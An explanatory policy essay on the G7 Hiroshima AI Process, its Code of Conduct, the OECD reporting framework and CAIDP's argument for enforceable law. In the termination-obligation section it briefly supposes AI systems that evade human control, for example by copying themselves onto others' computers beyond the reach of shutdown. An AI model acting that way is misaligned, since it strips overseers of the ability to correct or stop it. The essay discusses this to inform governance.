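# CAIDP's critique of the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and Code of Conduct

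## The G7 code, the reports to the OECD, and CAIDP

The Group of Seven (G7) began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023 to develop rules for advanced artificial intelligence. The main product of the process is a Code of Conduct, which sets out eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group based in the United States, supports the process and takes part in it, but argues that governments must turn its principles into enforceable law. The G7 has kept the code voluntary and encourages companies to report publicly how they apply it.

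A regulator or court can enforce a binding rule but not a voluntary commitment, which carries no legal penalty if broken. The organisers of a voluntary scheme can still set conditions, ask for evidence and remove members who break the terms. How much of this the G7 and its partners do depends on the details of their scheme.

### The Center for AI and Digital Policy

CAIDP is a non-profit research organisation in Washington, DC, and has had US charitable status since December 2021. Merve Hickok is its president and policy director, and its founder, Marc Rotenberg, is executive director. The group assesses national governments' AI policies in an annual survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*. It also trains policy specialists through an AI policy clinic and advises governments and international organisations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Anu Bradford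 sit on its board. Its published donors are mainly foundations and individuals, including the Omidyar Network and Craig Newmark Philanthropies.

CAIDP's stated goals include supporting new legal frameworks for AI, namely the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that opened for signature in 2024. Another goal is to monitor how governments carry out the 2019 AI Principles, a non-binding text from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that now runs the G7's reporting scheme. CAIDP's demand for law is therefore older and broader than its interest in HAIP. The group works with non-binding instruments while pressing for binding ones, and it has done the same with the G7's process, becoming an official supporter in 2025 while criticising the lack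 of enforcement.

### From the summit to the policy framework

According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), the G7 started the process in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. In September 2023 the digital ministers welcomed an OECD report on the technology's risks and opportunities. On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of guiding principles and the Code of Conduct, and called on developers of advanced AI to commit to the code. The leaders did not sign a treaty or promise to legislate, but they instructed their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

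The ministers met that deadline. On 1 December the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed a Comprehensive Policy Framework in four parts: the OECD's report, the guiding principles, the code, and a programme of joint projects on matters such as disinformation. They extended the principles from developers to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on responsible use. They also agreed a work plan, in which they promised to propose monitoring tools for the code and to publish a list of the organisations that commit to it. (CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, the group's own page on the subject, in one place dates the whole framework to 30 October. By the G7's documents the framework came a month after the code.)

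### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long, and its first paragraph describes it as "voluntary guidance for actions by organizations developing the most advanced AI systems". Companies, universities and public bodies may endorse it. It provides for no supervising authority, complaints procedure or penalties. Most of its verbs are "should" or "are encouraged to", often qualified by "as appropriate" or "where technically feasible". Its only "must" requires states to abide by their obligations under international human rights law.

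In the preamble, the G7 also wrote, "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions", so a country can be faithful to the code whether or not it legislates. It added that organisations should follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". This helps CAIDP's case, since the G7 itself presented the code as an interim measure. But the promise is weak, because an "approach" could be a statute, an agency's guidelines or a technical standard, and the G7 set no date for any of them. In December the ministers again acknowledged that policy instruments may vary among members.

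Three of the eleven actions deal directly with safety and security. Developers should identify and reduce risks before and during deployment (action 1), watch for vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards (action 2), and protect their systems, including model weights (the trained parameters), against theft and insider threats (action 6). Action 1, the most specific part of the code, calls for internal and independent external testing and lists dangers that testers should look for: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, control of physical systems and critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias and privacy breaches, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

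Action 7 covers watermarks and similar ways of identifying AI-generated content. Action 8 covers research on risks, action 9 the use of AI for problems such as the climate crisis, health and education, and action 10 international technical standards. Action 11 covers data quality, personal data and intellectual property.

The remaining three cover public reporting, incident sharing and risk management policies. They matter most for a dispute about accountability because without them outsiders would have little information to judge by.

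Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. Each report should include details of the evaluations for safety, security, societal and human rights risks; the system's capacities and significant limitations; an assessment of its effects on matters such as discrimination and privacy; and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave). The report should be clear enough for the businesses and people who use the system to interpret its output. The list is fairly demanding, but the G7 lets developers decide what counts as a "significant" release or as "meaningful information" about it.

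Under Action 4, which is looser, developers should "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents among themselves and with governments, civil society and academia. This includes evaluation reports and information about attempts to get around safeguards and dangerous capabilities, whether intended or not. Developers should share with public authorities "as appropriate" and in a way that safeguards intellectual property. The G7 did not define an incident, name an office to receive reports or set a deadline, so a company could keep a serious failure to itself for a year without clearly departing from the text.

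Action 5 calls on developers to write, follow and disclose policies for governance and risk management, update them regularly and train their staff in them. These include, "where appropriate", privacy policies for personal data, user prompts and system outputs. Outsiders can hold a company to the policies it publishes, but the company chooses what they contain, and the code sets no level of risk at which a developer should stop.

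One passage in the code resembles a prohibition. It states that organisations should not build or release advanced AI that would weaken democratic values, be particularly harmful to people or communities, help terrorists or criminals, or create substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, and it calls such uses "not acceptable". For CAIDP, a red line is a use or kind of AI that the law forbids outright, whatever safeguards a company offers. The passage falls short of this because it names no particular application and leaves each developer to decide what a substantial risk is. None of the code's eleven actions includes a duty to shut down a system that people can no longer control, though the code does list self-replicating models among the things to test for.

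### The Reporting Framework

In the code, the G7 also committed itself to proposing monitoring tools, and a scheme was running a little over fifteen months later. The mandate came from the ministers' meeting in Trento on 15 March 2024, held under Italy's presidency. An annex to their declaration, the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, contains a plan to monitor how organisations apply the code if they have committed to it "on a voluntary basis". The ministers wanted to foster accountability and to understand the code's "impact and effectiveness". The second aim provides a standard for judging the scheme that followed.

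At the G7's request, the OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from experts in business, academia, civil society and research institutes, and tested it with 20 organisations from 10 countries. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework*, which contains the findings, and the ministers' joint statement at Cernobbio, the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), both date this pilot from 19 July to 6 September 2024. CAIDP's timeline starts it on 9 July. If 9 July is wrong, the error may not have originated with CAIDP, because the Italian presidency also gave that date in the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

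Participants liked the draft's broad coverage and its fit with the code. They also found it repetitive, and fourteen of the twenty asked the OECD to merge overlapping questions. Twelve wanted clearer instructions, and nine wanted explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". The first two terms come from the code itself, so nearly half of the test group was unsure what some of its central words meant. Four participants worried about disclosing confidential or commercially sensitive information. The G7 kept all answers secret during the pilot, which the OECD said made participants more candid. The finished scheme makes answers public, which is far more useful to outsiders, but by the OECD's reasoning those answers are likely to be more guarded.

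The OECD opened the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025 and asked for first reports by 15 April. Thirteen companies had already pledged to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

To submit a report, an organisation must come from a jurisdiction that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative), or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. It then fills in the questionnaire, which in version 1.0 had 39 questions in seven sections, by the count of Bogen and colleagues. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), an article by lawyers at the firm Covington, describes the sections. The first is on how the organisation classifies, evaluates and tests for risks, and the second is on how it manages them and secures its information. The third covers the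 technical documentation and transparency reports it publishes. The fourth covers governance, staff training and incident response, and the fifth covers labels and watermarks. The sixth is on research into safety and societal risks, and the seventh is on what the organisation does for digital literacy and other public benefits.

The questions were open-ended, with no page limit. A respondent could describe a single model, the whole firm's practices or both, in as much detail as it could share. Bogen and colleagues saw this flexibility as both the appeal of version 1.0 and its main flaw, because very different organisations could take part but their answers were hard to compare.

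Each organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Staff of the OECD Secretariat then check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Under the rules the OECD posted for participants, the Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD publishes the full report on its website and lists the organisation, with its logo, under a HAIP "brand". Under the same rules, the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

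An organisation can lose its listing for reasons that include failing to report for more than a year, ignoring a request for further information, supplying information that it did not believe accurate, and acting inconsistently with its own report. The last two grounds could in principle hold companies to what they report. But the OECD does not say who would establish that a company had misreported, and its staff do not check the substance of reports, so a journalist, researcher or former employee would presumably have to discover it. The heaviest sanction in the rules is removal from a web page. The Covington lawyers point out in Inside Global Tech that neither the code nor the questionnaire rests on binding law, although both share themes with laws such as the EU's AI Act, which the OECD's principles also influenced.

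### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

Japan has gathered support for the process beyond the G7. In May 2024 it launched the Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that back HAIP. The Partners' Community, for companies, international bodies and civil society groups, followed in February 2025 with 16 founding members. Most were technology companies, and the others included the OECD, the World Bank, Japan's development agency and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. According to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the Community's main purposes are to help Friends Group governments spread and apply HAIP's ideas and to bring more companies into the Reporting Framework.

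Both bodies have grown quickly. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and one region in the Friends Group in October 2025, and 26 organisations in the Partners' Community, with CAIDP among ten recent arrivals. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) records 66 countries and regions and 38 organisations by the Tokyo meeting of March 2026. These figures measure diplomatic reach. A country can join without adopting any law on AI, and even the Action Plan that the Friends Group announced in Tokyo is a list of voluntary initiatives.

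### Version 2.0

At the same meeting the OECD announced a pilot of a revised questionnaire. It launched the new version, 2.0, in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. Companies had told the OECD they were unsure whether to answer as AI developers or as deployers, meaning organisations that put a system to use. The biggest change is that the OECD (2026) now separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the questions that fit its role. It also simplified the form, with small and medium-sized firms in mind, and linked it to an existing OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

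Several questions now also combine tick-boxes with free text, as the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains, so a reader can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each describes it. The seven themes remain, but new questions cover the risks and controls specific to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence by using software tools. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* discusses this subject.

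More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP, the online retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. The G7 wrote the code for the "most advanced AI systems", and the list extends well beyond the companies that develop them. Wider membership may well spread good habits among ordinary users of AI, but it adds little public information about the few companies whose models prompted the Hiroshima summit to act.

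The OECD kept its earlier position on verification. The rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* contain the same sentence about not assessing substance and the same grounds for removal. Tick-boxes make it easier to see that one company claims a safeguard that another does not, but readers still have to take the company's word that the safeguard exists or check independently.

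## What CAIDP has asked of the G7

On 24 February 2023, before the Hiroshima process began and nearly three months before the summit, CAIDP asked the G7 for actionable standards for measuring progress on AI and for public input into the G7's work. In its newsletter, CAIDP (2023) described this as a request for "AI Oversight and Privacy Standards". On 28 April it sent a further statement to the G7's digital ministers.

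CAIDP seems to have said little in public about the code when it came out in October 2023. The list of statements on its website includes none about the code from that time. CAIDP may well have commented, though, because these records are incomplete. The list also omits the letter of February 2023, and the online newsletter archive jumps from 6 March to 20 November 2023. CAIDP says that the 2025 edition of its annual survey covers the process. According to the November newsletter, the group had made a new filing in its complaint against OpenAI at the US Federal Trade Commission and had asked the US Senate to support the Council of Europe's treaty. Both were attempts to get enforceable rules or to use existing ones.

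### The statement to the Kananaskis summit

CAIDP made its main case about HAIP in a statement to the G7 leaders on 2 June 2025, shortly before their summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Hickok and Rotenberg signed the statement. CAIDP welcomed the first company reports, which the OECD had published six weeks earlier, as "a meaningful step toward greater public accountability and transparency", and credited HAIP with "critical progress in shaping international standards". But it argued that voluntary commitments cannot supply "the legal clarity needed to protect human rights" when AI plays a growing part in people's lives, and urged the leaders to turn HAIP's principles into enforceable law.

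The argument is short, and it helps to separate its steps:

1. AI increasingly affects the lives of individuals, communities and nations, and therefore their human rights.
2. To protect those rights, countries need legal clarity about what the developers and users of AI must do.
3. Voluntary commitments do not provide legal clarity.
4. HAIP's principles are a sound basis for law.
5. Therefore the G7 governments should turn HAIP's principles into enforceable law.

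CAIDP does not state the fourth step, but the conclusion requires it and the group's praise for the process implies it. The third step is nearly true by definition, because a voluntary commitment creates no legal duty that could be clear or unclear. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step, where "legal clarity" can mean two things. It can mean that a company knows what it has to do. A detailed voluntary standard can provide that, sometimes better than a statute that demands "reasonable care". It can also mean that a person rejected by a hiring system knows what she can demand, from whom, and which court or regulator will back her, which no voluntary standard can provide. The argument is much stronger if CAIDP has the rejected applicant in mind, as its emphasis on human rights suggests.

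An opponent could still reply that she already has legal claims under privacy, discrimination and consumer protection law. CAIDP itself relies on consumer protection law in its complaint against OpenAI. To complete its argument, it has to show that existing law leaves gaps, and its four recommendations to the G7 leaders are best read as a list of what it thinks is missing.

### The treaty, the regulators and the standards

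CAIDP asked G7 leaders to ratify the Framework Convention, establish red lines and a termination obligation, ensure that AI systems affecting people's rights meet certain standards, and adopt the recommendations of the G7's data protection authorities.

The request for ratification is the most concrete of these, because a government either ratifies a treaty or does not. In *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), CAIDP stresses that the treaty is legally binding and open to countries outside Europe, which matters because the G7 includes the United States, Canada and Japan. CAIDP has campaigned for the treaty around the world. Its founder, Rotenberg, helped write the treaty, so he knows the text well and has a stake in its success. In *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), he records that he sat on both the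 Council of Europe's expert group on AI and the committee that followed.

CAIDP has not treated the treaty's legal form as enough, however. During the negotiations it published *CALL FOR ACTION*, an appeal in which Canadian civil society leaders warned that a "hollowed-out Convention" would do little to protect people. Any law based on HAIP would also need content that protects people. If parliaments enacted the code's wording unchanged, the law would be binding, but a company could hardly break it because the wording is so heavily qualified.

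CAIDP asked the G7 leaders to adopt the recommendations of the G7's own data protection authorities, who already held views similar to CAIDP's. In an October 2024 statement, the authorities observed that governments were translating the main privacy messages of earlier AI principles into legal instruments, and gave the Framework Convention as an example (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2024).

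CAIDP wants standards of transparency, contestability (a person's ability to challenge a decision) and human oversight for "all rights-impacting AI systems". It does not spell these out in the recommendation, but the earlier *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) give a fair idea of what they involve. The guidelines are twelve principles from The Public Voice, a civil society coalition founded by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the American privacy group that Rotenberg then led. They give everyone the right to know the basis of an AI decision about them, including the factors, logic and techniques behind it, and the right to a final decision by a person.

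In an explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice acknowledged limits to both rights. It accepted that an individual may be unable to understand the basis for a particular decision, but held that an explanation must still be possible. It also accepted that a human cannot approve every move of a self-driving car in advance, but said that a person should assess the outcome when such a system fails.

These standards would go well beyond a legal version of HAIP. The G7 wrote its code for the developers of the most advanced systems, but ordinary software can also affect someone's rights, for example by scoring applications for a job or a welfare benefit. However, none of CAIDP's four recommendations would require companies to submit HAIP reports or give anyone the job of checking them, though compulsory reporting would seem the obvious first step for a group that wants to translate HAIP into law.

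### Red lines

CAIDP made its fullest public case for prohibitions nine months before the summit. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024), co-written by CAIDP's associate director, Christabel Randolph, argued that bans on dangerous products are a normal part of regulation. For example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, and the Food and Drug Administration has banned powdered surgical gloves. The European Union's AI Act already prohibits several uses of AI, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases.

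In an impact assessment, an organisation studies the likely effects of a system before using it. Randolph and Rotenberg's best argument is that an assessment has no real consequence unless it can end in a "no go", as an environmental assessment can. The G7's code does not include that option.

They also quote the passage in which the G7 called certain harmful uses of AI "not acceptable", and take it as evidence of growing agreement on prohibitions. The passage has very little legal value but is more useful politically, because it shows the G7 has accepted that some AI should not exist. Which AI that is, and who would enforce the decision, are still to be settled. The G7's privacy officials had already gone further in 2021, when, according to CAIDP's page about the G7, they declared that "red lines" were needed for AI incompatible with fundamental rights.

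The comparison with lawn darts is limited because a safety agency can describe a lawn dart precisely and ban its sale, while the same AI model may help one customer write letters and another track dissidents. CAIDP recommended that the G7 leaders ban "AI technologies that violate human rights". Such a ban adds little by itself, because states already have a duty not to violate human rights. It would have force only with a list of prohibited practices, as in the EU's law. The list could include facial surveillance and other mass biometric identification, which CAIDP wants banned, as well as secret profiling by any institution and general-purpose scoring of citizens by governments, which the 2018 guidelines would prohibit. CAIDP's recommendation to the leaders names none of these practices.

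### The termination obligation

The duty to shut down an AI system that people can no longer control also comes from the 2018 guidelines. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Giovanni Buttarelli, endorsed them at their launch that October. The last of the twelve principles gives an institution that has established an AI system "an affirmative obligation to terminate the system if human control" is no longer possible. In its memorandum, The Public Voice called this "the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system" and explained that systems must remain within human control and that the institution should terminate any system that cannot.

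The G7 was already familiar with the idea that people should be able to control AI. According to CAIDP, Japan's communications minister proposed international rules in 2016 to make AI networks "controllable by human beings". The guidelines also specified what must happen if control is lost and who must act.

Shortly before the launch, the drafters changed the condition for terminating a system. A September 2018 version published by EPIC required an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control". The final text requires it to act once control is no longer possible. The older wording was awkward, but it covered an institution that could foresee losing control. The final wording has a practical problem, because a system that nobody can control may also be one that nobody can switch off. CAIDP's 2025 phrase, "AI systems that evade human control", makes the problem clearer. If a model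 has copied itself to other people's computers, or if its developer has published the weights, an order to the developer will not reach every copy.

A workable version of the duty would therefore have to start earlier. Developers would need to keep a tested way to shut their systems down and watch for signs that control is weakening, and some authority would need the power to decide when a system must be shut down. CAIDP's recommendation covers none of this and does not define control. Randolph and Rotenberg mention that, under President Biden, the White House's budget office directed US federal agencies to decommission AI systems that affected safety or rights and failed to meet minimum practices. This model avoids part of the difficulty because an inspector can check whether an agency has followed a required practice far more easily than whether it is still in control.

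### The same case before the privacy regulators

On 12 June 2025, ten days after writing to the leaders, CAIDP made a submission to the G7's data protection authorities, who were about to hold a roundtable in Canada. It again began with praise, commending the authorities for their "foundational work" in contributing to HAIP and for the emphasis on meaningful transparency. It repeated its calls for the termination obligation and for standards of transparency, contestability and human oversight, and asked for red lines against systems that breach data protection law or exploit personal data in violation of human rights.

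It also made two requests of the authorities that it had not made of the leaders. It asked them to enforce the principles in their own statement on AI and children, and to clarify the standards for privacy-enhancing technologies, which are techniques such as encryption that let organisations use data while exposing less of it. CAIDP placed these within "Data Free Flow with Trust", the G7's policy of letting data cross borders while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property.

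In the following week, the leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity, and the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) adopted one on responsible innovation and children's privacy. It makes sense for CAIDP to address the authorities, because they are regulators and the G7's leaders, meeting as the G7, are not. But each authority can enforce only its own country's law. A joint statement on children gives them no new powers, so in practice they could at most interpret existing law in its light. A system that breaches data protection law is already unlawful, but a red line would let a regulator forbid a type of system in advance instead of investigating each operator after the harm. CAIDP addressed the G7 again on 2 February 2026, with a submission to the French presidency.

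### Accountability in practice

CAIDP's statements to the G7 contain little detail about implementation mechanisms. CAIDP gave the EU much more detail when the European Commission's AI Office was overseeing a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. That code is voluntary, like the G7's, but it sets out ways to meet duties that the AI Act imposes on developers whether or not they sign.

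In its comments on the first draft, CAIDP asked for a risk assessment of every general-purpose model before deployment and periodic independent assessments afterwards. Accredited evaluators with no conflict of interest would examine the models. Developers would have to disclose how they select and collect their data, and report incidents in a standard form. CAIDP also wanted legal protection ("safe harbors") for outsiders who test a system in good faith for research, and it wanted the code to recognise large-scale violations of fundamental rights as a systemic risk. Assessing every general-purpose model would be expensive for small developers as well as the largest laboratories.

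CAIDP had taken part in the plenary and three of the working groups, and by the third draft it thought the text was getting worse. It objected that the drafters had made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional, which it called "UNACCEPTABLE". It also complained that developers would have to disclose little more than contact details and that the draft weakened copyright protection. It asked the drafters to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to".

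That last request bears directly on Hiroshima, since the G7 code often uses the phrase "are encouraged to". It also shows that CAIDP does not object to codes as such. It will help write a voluntary code if a law backs it and the signatories make definite commitments. By this standard, HAIP lacks the law, much of the definite wording and the independent evaluator. Governments could supply the wording and the evaluator without legislation, by revising the code and paying someone to check the reports. CAIDP did not ask the leaders for either in June 2025. It would have had a stronger case if it had done so, because governments that refuse to legislate have fewer reasons to refuse an audit.

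### A critic inside the Partners' Community

In the statement of 2 June 2025, CAIDP also announced that it had recently become "one of the first civil society members" of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. Strictly, the Friends Group consists of countries, and CAIDP belongs to the Partners' Community that supports it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications did not announce the membership until 29 October, possibly because it was grouping several admissions into one announcement. It announced nine other organisations at the same time, which by CAIDP's account included Anthropic, Adobe, the World Economic Forum and the United Nations Development Programme. CAIDP's "one of the first" is fair, although SaferAI had been a founding member since February.

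CAIDP's criticism is harder for governments to dismiss than that of a group that opposes everything the G7 does on AI, because CAIDP has praised the process and joined it but still found it insufficient. The group remained critical after joining. In the same document, it said it was a member and attacked reliance on voluntary commitments.

The drawbacks of membership are less visible. Japan can now count CAIDP among the 38 organisations that support HAIP, and anyone who reads the list without the statements will assume that CAIDP is satisfied with the process. By joining a body that recruits companies to the Reporting Framework, CAIDP has lent its name to the growth of a scheme it considers inadequate. Its fellow members include companies it wants governments to regulate, including OpenAI, which it complained about to the Federal Trade Commission. In return, it presumably gets a hearing from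 officials. CAIDP displays its membership prominently on its page about the process but does not credit it there with any change to the code or the questionnaire.

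## The case for a voluntary code

Most supporters of the voluntary code made their case before CAIDP wrote to the G7 leaders in June 2025, and several also wanted binding law. CAIDP has not answered them individually, but its position implies a reply to each of their main arguments.

### Agreement in months

In May 2023 the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed two years earlier. Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, wanted something sooner for generative AI, and thought a code of conduct could emerge quickly while legislators in places such as the EU, Canada and India worked on their rules (Reuters, 2023). She wanted talks within weeks or a few months, with industry taking part, so that society could trust what was happening.

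The dates support her argument. The G7 leaders welcomed the code five months after the Hiroshima summit, whereas the AI Act took about three years from proposal to publication. The G7 also needed wording that would suit governments that disagreed about whether to legislate at all. At Hiroshima the leaders had recognised that policy instruments for trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members" (quoted in CAIDP's *G7 and Artificial Intelligence*). A shared law would have forced them to agree on definitions, penalties and an enforcement body. Even non-binding texts can be hard to agree on. At the Paris ministers' meeting of May 2026, the energy impact of AI was a sticking point with the United States, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), and the ministers ended up covering only energy consumption.

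Vestager was defending the code as a first step, and her colleague Věra Jourová said in October 2023 that it would act as a bridge until regulation was in place, as Foo (2023) reported for Reuters. When the G7 leaders welcomed the code later that month, the European Commission announced in *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) that it would "complement, at international level, the legally binding rules" of the AI Act. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen urged developers to sign and implement the code as soon as possible. The Commission, one of the code's main backers, therefore never meant it as a substitute for law. Foo reported that Japan and the United States had taken a more hands-off approach to boost growth. Some governments could welcome the code as a supplement to legislation and others as an alternative, which probably helped them agree so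 fast.

CAIDP could reply that speed was a good reason for a code in 2023 but becomes a weaker one every year. It could also point to the Framework Convention, which the Council of Europe adopted about seven months after the G7 published its code. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by the law scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), notes that the G7 countries took part in the treaty process too. Countries with different legal systems can evidently agree on a binding text. But companies can follow a code from the day it appears, while a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The "hollowed-out Convention" that Canadian campaigners feared also suggests that seeking broad agreement on a treaty can weaken its terms.

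### One report for several governments

A company that sells an AI model throughout the G7 faces the rules of seven countries and the European Union. Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that interoperable rules would spare it duplicate compliance costs. Rules are interoperable when the work a company does to satisfy one government also counts, at least in part, toward satisfying another. They compared the code with laws, bills and guidelines in Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found a large overlap. They want the G7 to add a standard format for transparency reports, so that a company could disclose the same facts in the same way everywhere. John Kirton of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto also argues for a common or coordinated approach in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), so that large technology firms do not have to meet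 eight different sets of rules.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe two ways a non-binding code can do this. It can influence conduct directly, since companies may follow it as good governance or because they expect regulation, businesses can refer to it in contracts, and courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for harm. Governments can also bring the code into their own law by citing it, writing rules with similar content or incorporating it formally. Japan has already put the Hiroshima principles into its AI guidelines for business, though these too are voluntary. The scholars thought that a Canadian bill might make such principles enforceable. By June 2025 that looked less likely, because Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said the country would not pursue comprehensive regulation alone, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance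 at the G7*.

CAIDP wants the code brought into national law. The implied reply, which CAIDP has not made itself, is that companies save money because the rules are alike, and binding rules can be alike too. A voluntary report saves little if each regulator still requires its own forms, and neither the Montréal nor the Paris ministers asked regulators to accept HAIP reports in place of those forms. A defender of the code can answer that the G7 has no prospect of identical binding rules, so a shared questionnaire is as close to uniform rules as companies can get for now. That is a fair point about politics, but it gives no reason to prefer a voluntary scheme if the politics change.

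Habuka and Socol de la Osa also acknowledge that the code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility", and they would add a glossary, risk categories, certification and repeated audits. They want people harmed by AI systems to have a means of redress, and suggest that governments discuss shifting the burden of proof in such cases. They also favour explanations of AI decisions and effective oversight of high-risk uses. Much of this is close to what CAIDP asks for, although Habuka and Socol de la Osa would begin by improving the code.

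### Room for revision

One argument for a voluntary code is that AI changes faster than most statutes. The G7 leaders (2023) promised to review and update the principles and the code to keep them "fit for purpose and responsive to this rapidly evolving technology". Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the G7 left the term "advanced AI systems" loosely defined for the same reason. The best evidence for this argument is that the OECD added questions about AI agents to the Reporting Framework little more than a year after it opened. The G7 has been slower with the code. When its ministers met in Paris in May 2026, two and a half years after the leaders had promised a review, they commended the new questionnaire but mentioned no change to the code's eleven actions.

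CAIDP's work on the EU's code of practice suggests it would answer that legislators can put lasting duties in a statute and leave the technical detail to a code that officials update. Revision can also weaken a text, as CAIDP complained during the EU drafting. Some of CAIDP's demands would hardly need revision. A ban on scoring citizens, for instance, does not depend on how the scoring software works.

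### Commercial reasons to disclose

Salesforce, an interested party, makes the business case for reporting. It sells AI agents and other software to companies, was among the first to file a HAIP report and contributed to version 2.0. *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, by its chief ethical and humane use officer, Goldman (2026), on the OECD's website, calls regulatory fragmentation "the real threat" and a common framework critical to trust. A firm that buys AI wants to know how the supplier tests it and who is responsible when it fails. If suppliers publish comparable answers, the careful ones can win customers and the others have a reason to improve. The G7 leaders used similar reasoning at Kananaskis, where they called trust essential for giving customers assurance, especially when small firms deploy powerful technologies.

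For this to work, buyers must be able to compare the reports and believe them, but the OECD does not check their substance. Companies must also be willing to disclose things that might put customers off. Comments from the Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade body, give some reason for doubt. On 24 October 2023, six days before the code came out, the association sent the US government its *Feedback on the G7 International Draft Guiding Principles* (2023), which praised the G7's effort to align policy and its acceptance that domestic laws may differ. The association also asked for less demanding principles in several areas. It said that independent external testing might suit certain high-risk uses but should not be the default, and that developers should be able to limit what they share for reasons of privacy, contract, national security and trade secrecy. It wanted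 the principles to cover only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", a threshold from the White House's voluntary commitments that would have excluded every model then on the market.

Some of these requests were reasonable. SIIA compared AI to a hammer, which can repair a chair or injure someone, and argued that no developer can guard against every unanticipated misuse. Publishing details of a security flaw can also help attackers. But if disclosure reliably brought in business, the industry would have had less reason to ask for limits on it.

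CAIDP has not addressed the commercial argument directly, but its concern with rights points to a gap in that argument. The people an AI system harms are often not its customers. An employer can switch to another supplier of hiring software, but an applicant whom the software rejects has no such power over the supplier.

### From Kananaskis to Evian

The G7 leaders met at Kananaskis two weeks after CAIDP's appeal. Their statement on AI for Prosperity of 17 June 2025 dealt mainly with the spread of AI in government, small firms and developing countries, and with the energy AI needs. The leaders promised to use HAIP's outcomes to build business and consumer trust and to raise awareness of the Reporting Framework. The G7 Research Group counted 47 AI commitments in the statement and saw a deliberate shift away from risks, which had been the subject of 21 of the 24 AI commitments at the 2018 Charlevoix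 summit.

Shamir and Khullar (2025), two analysts at the research institute RAND Europe, thought the leaders had neglected the most advanced models. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* suggested joint research on evaluating AI capabilities and coordinated disclosure by companies, building on the code. Neither step needed a new law, so the leaders had passed over modest improvements as well as CAIDP's larger ones. Kirton reports more favourable results. G7 members' compliance with their digital commitments from Kananaskis averaged 91%, and the United States scored 84%, so governments often keep promises that nobody can enforce. But a promise to raise awareness is easy to keep, and the figures do not cover what AI companies do under the code.

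In Montréal on 9 December 2025, G7 digital ministers credited the Reporting Framework with reinforcing accountability "through voluntary actions by AI providers" and encouraged the OECD to publish guidance to help readers understand the reports (G7, 2025). G7 ministers went a little further in Paris on 29 May 2026 (G7, 2026). They acknowledged that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical and biological capabilities, and favoured a "pro-innovation approach" to such risks. They also announced discussions with the OECD and an international network of AI evaluators on making risk assessments easier to compare. That could make company reports more useful, but the ministers committed only to talks and set no deadline.

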